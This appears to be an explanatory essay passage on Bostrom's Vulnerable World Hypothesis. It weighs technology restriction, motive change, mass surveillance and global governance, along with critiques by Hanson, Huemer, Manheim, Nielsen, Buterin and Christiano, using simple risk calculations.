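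Slow institutions cause a further problem when several discoveries come close together. Suppose there are five dangerous discoveries, each needing 12 years of government work to make safe, and the government can deal with only one at a time. If they arrive 20 years apart, each is dangerous for 12 years, making 60 years of exposure in total. If they arrive two years apart, the later ones have to wait, so the last is dangerous for 52 years and the total rises to 160. If each year of exposure carries a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, the same five discoveries carry an overall risk of 55 per cent instead of 26 per cent.

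If a government finished each defence in six years instead of 12, the 55 per cent would fall to 30 per cent, nearly cancelling the effect of discoveries coming ten times as fast.

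## What could protect a world in which the discovery comes either way?

Even if someone eventually finds a recipe for ruin, with or without superintelligence, civilization could survive it. Bostrom's hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps advancing while policing, global governance and human motives stay roughly as they are. He thinks that restricting technology or changing motives would help only a little, but that much stronger policing and global governance could together deal with most vulnerabilities.

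### Restricting technology

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development everywhere is unrealistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He thinks it makes more sense to give up a few particularly dangerous lines of research. His main example is laser enrichment of uranium, because he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for an easier route to bomb material.

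Companies have pursued laser enrichment anyway. The Australian company Silex developed a laser process in the 1990s, and the US government classified the details in 2001. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2012. The American Physical Society unsuccessfully petitioned the commission to assess the risk of nuclear proliferation before granting such licences. The developers never built the plant, because demand for enriched uranium fell.

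In 2025 Global Laser Enrichment, which Silex owns jointly with the Canadian uranium company Cameco, applied for a licence to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and announced that it had completed a large demonstration. That August the commission accepted the application for review, which it expected to finish in early 2027. Demand for enrichment has recovered, partly because the United States wants to stop relying on Russia for it.

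A poor market has therefore delayed laser enrichment more than caution has. That is discouraging, because restraint should be easy here. Few companies can do the work, governments understand the danger, and centrifuges already make the same product.

Restricting equipment may be easier than restricting research. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored suppliers could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Such controls work when attackers need something scarce, but would do little against a weapon made from household materials.

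### Changing motives

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology, so he treats each order of magnitude for that number as about equally likely.

If the residual has 8,000 members, and the number of attackers needed lies somewhere between one and 8,000 on that kind of scale, halving the residual helps only if the number is above 4,000. The chance of that is

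ln 2 / ln 8,000 ≈ 0.077

or about 8 per cent. In every other case, the remaining 4,000 people are still enough.

Changing motives could achieve more against Type 2a vulnerabilities, where only a few governments would have to become more peaceful. Bostrom writes that a safe first strike would be far less alarming if rival countries felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### Watching everyone

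Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" checks the feed and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The Orwellian names suggest that Bostrom knows the scheme sounds oppressive. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and both people and machines monitor the officers.

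He says that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The table contains a check of this claim using rounded figures for population and output. Purchasing-power parity adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries.

| Year and price per person | Total cost | Share of world output at market prices | Share at purchasing-power parity |
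|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, $140 | $1.1 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026, $140 | $1.2 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2026, $180 (about $140 in 2019 money) | $1.5 trillion | 1.2% | 0.7% |

When Bostrom published the paper, his claim was true only at purchasing-power parity. At market prices, it would have been true only if the system cost less than about $113 per person. Market prices are the better guide to the cost of cameras and data centres, but purchasing-power parity is better for officers' wages.

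The difference hardly matters for the world as a whole, since even 1.2 per cent of output is about half of what governments spend on their armed forces. It matters more in the poorest countries, such as Burundi, where $140 was more than half of output per person in 2019. Richer countries would have to pay for them.

The $140 is also hypothetical, and the real cost would depend heavily on how often the AI sends video to human officers. Reviewing one minute per person per month would take fewer than a million officers. Reviewing one minute per person per day would take about 28 million, and paying them $20,000 each would use up nearly half the budget.

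Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. If 8,000 people each made one attempt at starting a pandemic that would kill billions, the system would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. It could be less accurate against easy nukes. If it missed one attempt in 100, the attackers would destroy about 80 cities, which is horrifying but might fall short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

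False alarms would do harm too. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. If each prisoner's chance were exactly 1 per cent, there would be 99 innocent prisoners for every real plotter, or nearly 800,000 if there were 8,000 plotters. He thinks the public would probably support such a policy after losing a few great cities.

Governments would need years to build such a system, but a dangerous result might spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of it.

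Bostrom stops short of recommending mass surveillance. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him on this point. The commenter reads him as claiming only that such surveillance would be necessary if a single misuse of some biotechnology could kill billions.

### Governing every state

One careless country could make everyone else's policing useless, because a pandemic that started there would spread. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of policing its territory well enough, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 14 per cent. Bostrom therefore wants global governance strong enough to compel every state to take part, including those that refuse because they value privacy.

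He doubts that governments could arrange this in a hurry. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This history is a good reason not to wait until a new danger is obvious, but also to doubt that governments would build strong global institutions beforehand.

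Strong institutions would bring a danger of their own. Bostrom accepts that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to try anything better. If the chance of such a capture were 0.5 per cent each year, it would be 39 per cent over a century. A world government might therefore be more dangerous than the weapons it was supposed to control.

### Is the danger growing?

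In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong governance but says almost nothing about its disadvantages, on the grounds that people already know them. Hanson thinks anyone who searches the distant future for unfamiliar advantages should search just as hard for unfamiliar disadvantages.

Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has yet to see data showing that guns, germs, aircraft or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often warn. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by an index of lethality. An AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons also need large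 support teams.

Recent history partly supports Kelly's claim. Fire is an old technology, and in 2003 a lone arsonist used it to kill 192 people on the underground in Daegu, South Korea. But the claim leaves out small groups, and 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001.

The lack of a trend is weak evidence against black balls, since no one could have predicted Hiroshima from records of bomb damage up to 1944. Hanson's point is stronger against people who say they can already see the danger approaching.

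He also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law in response to extreme cases, and he thinks policy about the future calls for the same caution. An unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent is very hard to weigh against an unlikely disaster that it would cause. He says policymakers responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology. His priority is to make governance work better, so that people get its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

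### A libertarian's case for tyranny

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reluctantly reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's, through an argument against liberty that he calls hard to answer. As technology advances, he argues, people can produce larger effects at lower cost, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and among eight billion people, somebody will want to.

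Huemer considers two milder remedies and finds both inadequate. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not be able to identify them all in advance. They could also build defences, but destruction is usually cheaper. He recalls that when the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara answered that the United States would build more missiles, because they cost less than missile defences. Huemer is left with constant monitoring of everybody, especially government officials, and ends by asking readers for a better idea.

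One reader replied that states have destroyed whole peoples, which no lone criminal has done. Huemer agreed, but said this point doesn't help against deranged individuals. Another reader suggested that civilization might grow as fast as its weapons, so that one attacker could destroy only a small part of it. Huemer answered that people are much closer to world-destroying weapons than to settling other planets. In the forum discussion *Mike Huemer on the case for tyranny*, a commenter objects that monitoring everyone creates a single point of failure and leaves the people in charge unaccountable. Another commenter reports that by 2021 Huemer had become interested in "distributed monitoring", though he was not ready to advocate it.

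His argument relies on a trend continuing, so Hanson's demand for data applies to it. The missile example is also a poor guide to lone attackers, because the superpowers had comparable budgets. Even if stopping a $10,000 attack cost a thousand times as much as carrying it out, a government could easily afford the $10 million. Defence becomes unaffordable only if the government has to protect every place against many kinds of attack at once.

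### A fragile world

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), adds a fifth kind of vulnerability to Bostrom's list. Civilization might collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because harmless inventions can pile up until everything depends on everything else. If a system needs all of its *N* parts to work, and part *i* independently fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is

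1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If each part independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5 per cent with 100 parts and 63 per cent with 1,000.

Manheim uses farming as an example. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and a fault in one of these can affect thousands of farms at once.

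Manheim says that the hypothesis fails if any of its three assumptions is false. These are that at least one critical system will continue to become more efficient and less resilient, that people will not become so rich that they can easily afford spare capacity, and that some weaknesses will stay hard to foresee. He accepts that engineers have deliberately made computer networks resilient. In the example above, if each of the 1,000 parts had an equally reliable backup that failed independently, the chance of collapse would drop from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

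Bostrom and Manheim could both be right, but fragility makes worldwide surveillance, one of Bostrom's remedies, look worse. Such a system would be complex and tightly connected, so one fault could disable it everywhere. Fragility would also make more discoveries count as recipes for ruin, because an attacker needs less destructive power to bring down a civilization that can't absorb shocks.

### Protection without central control

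Nielsen takes surveillance seriously but asks whether people could design it to increase liberty. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance," a system that detects and stops catastrophic attacks while guaranteeing at least as much freedom as people have today. He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical.

He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. He expects some improvements to be easy, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition and have rarely divided the work among organizations with different motives.

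Nielsen hasn't worked out how to build such a system. The comparison with Apple also offers limited reassurance, because Apple has no power to arrest people, and a system that has to stop attacks would need the power to use force, or police who act on its warnings.

His example of fire safety, which also depends on building laws and fire brigades, suggests how the world might need less surveillance. Americans spent $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, and were protected without anyone monitoring everyone who could start a fire. That spending comes to more than $900 per person, over six times the price of Bostrom's freedom tag.

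Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a programme called d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic". D/acc is a form of differential technological development that favours defences which don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous, such as better air filtration, vaccines and more secure software.

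Defences like these can work against a disease that nobody has seen before. Without them, each person infected with a new virus might infect six others. If air filters halve transmission, masks halve it again and early detection prevents 40 per cent of the remaining infections, each person infects 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If each person would otherwise infect 12 others, the same measures reduce that only to 1.8, and the epidemic keeps growing.

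Somebody also has to pay for protection, and Nielsen points out that Bostrom and Buterin both leave open how to make it profitable. If an air filter costs a building's owner $10,000, saves her $6,000 in sick leave and saves her neighbours $8,000, it is worth buying overall, but she won't buy it without a subsidy. Governments can also tax products that harm others (a Pigouvian tax), and Nielsen wonders about taxing dangerous AI this way.

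There may be no defence against some recipes for mass destruction. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) calls these "dominant recipes for ruin". Nielsen's extreme example, which he finds implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to it. He considers tiny machines that copy themselves without limit a more serious possibility.

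Buterin doesn't rely entirely on decentralized defences either. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two if AI caused an emergency.

### Would superintelligence make protection easier?

A superintelligence could make surveillance cheaper and less intrusive, because it could examine every feed itself and show humans nothing unless it found someone preparing an attack. But this would also remove a traditional obstacle to tyranny, which is that a ruler needs many people to cooperate. In 1989 the Stasi employed about 91,000 people, any of whom might have leaked or disobeyed, while a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need hardly anyone.

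Restricting research might also become easier for a while. If superintelligent research needs enormous data centres, governments could monitor a few hundred buildings instead of eight billion people. That would help prevent a discovery, but controlling computers would achieve little once a recipe for ruin was public, because such a recipe is simple to carry out.

A superintelligence might help most with global governance, by checking whether states comply with an agreement and proposing terms they could all accept. However, a state that expected to win the race to superintelligence would have less reason to sign such an agreement.

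The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Handling destructive technology* (2016) that solving AI control, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is just "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination. Other destructive technologies will follow AI, and people will have to coordinate to survive them. If people could already coordinate well enough to stop anyone from using such technologies, they could also stop anyone from building uncontrolled AI. Christiano still considers work on control highly valuable because it gives people more time to learn to coordinate, with AI to help them.

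In Christiano's rough model, *P₁* is the chance that people learn to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and *P₂* is the chance that they do so before the next destructive technology after it. Solving AI control would raise the chance of survival from *P₁* to 1 if AI were the last such danger, but only to *P₂* if another is coming. Christiano thinks that people who fail to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives have at least an even chance of learning to before the next technology does.

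If *P₁* is 20 per cent, an even chance makes *P₂* 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 per cent. Solving control then adds 40 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 80, so the later danger halves the value of solving it. An even chance seemed very high to one reader, because Christiano had argued only that AI could help coordination about as much as it helps destruction. If the chance were one in ten, solving control would add eight points.

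Nielsen is more pessimistic because he thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, that work leaves people less time to learn to coordinate before the next destructive technology arrives.
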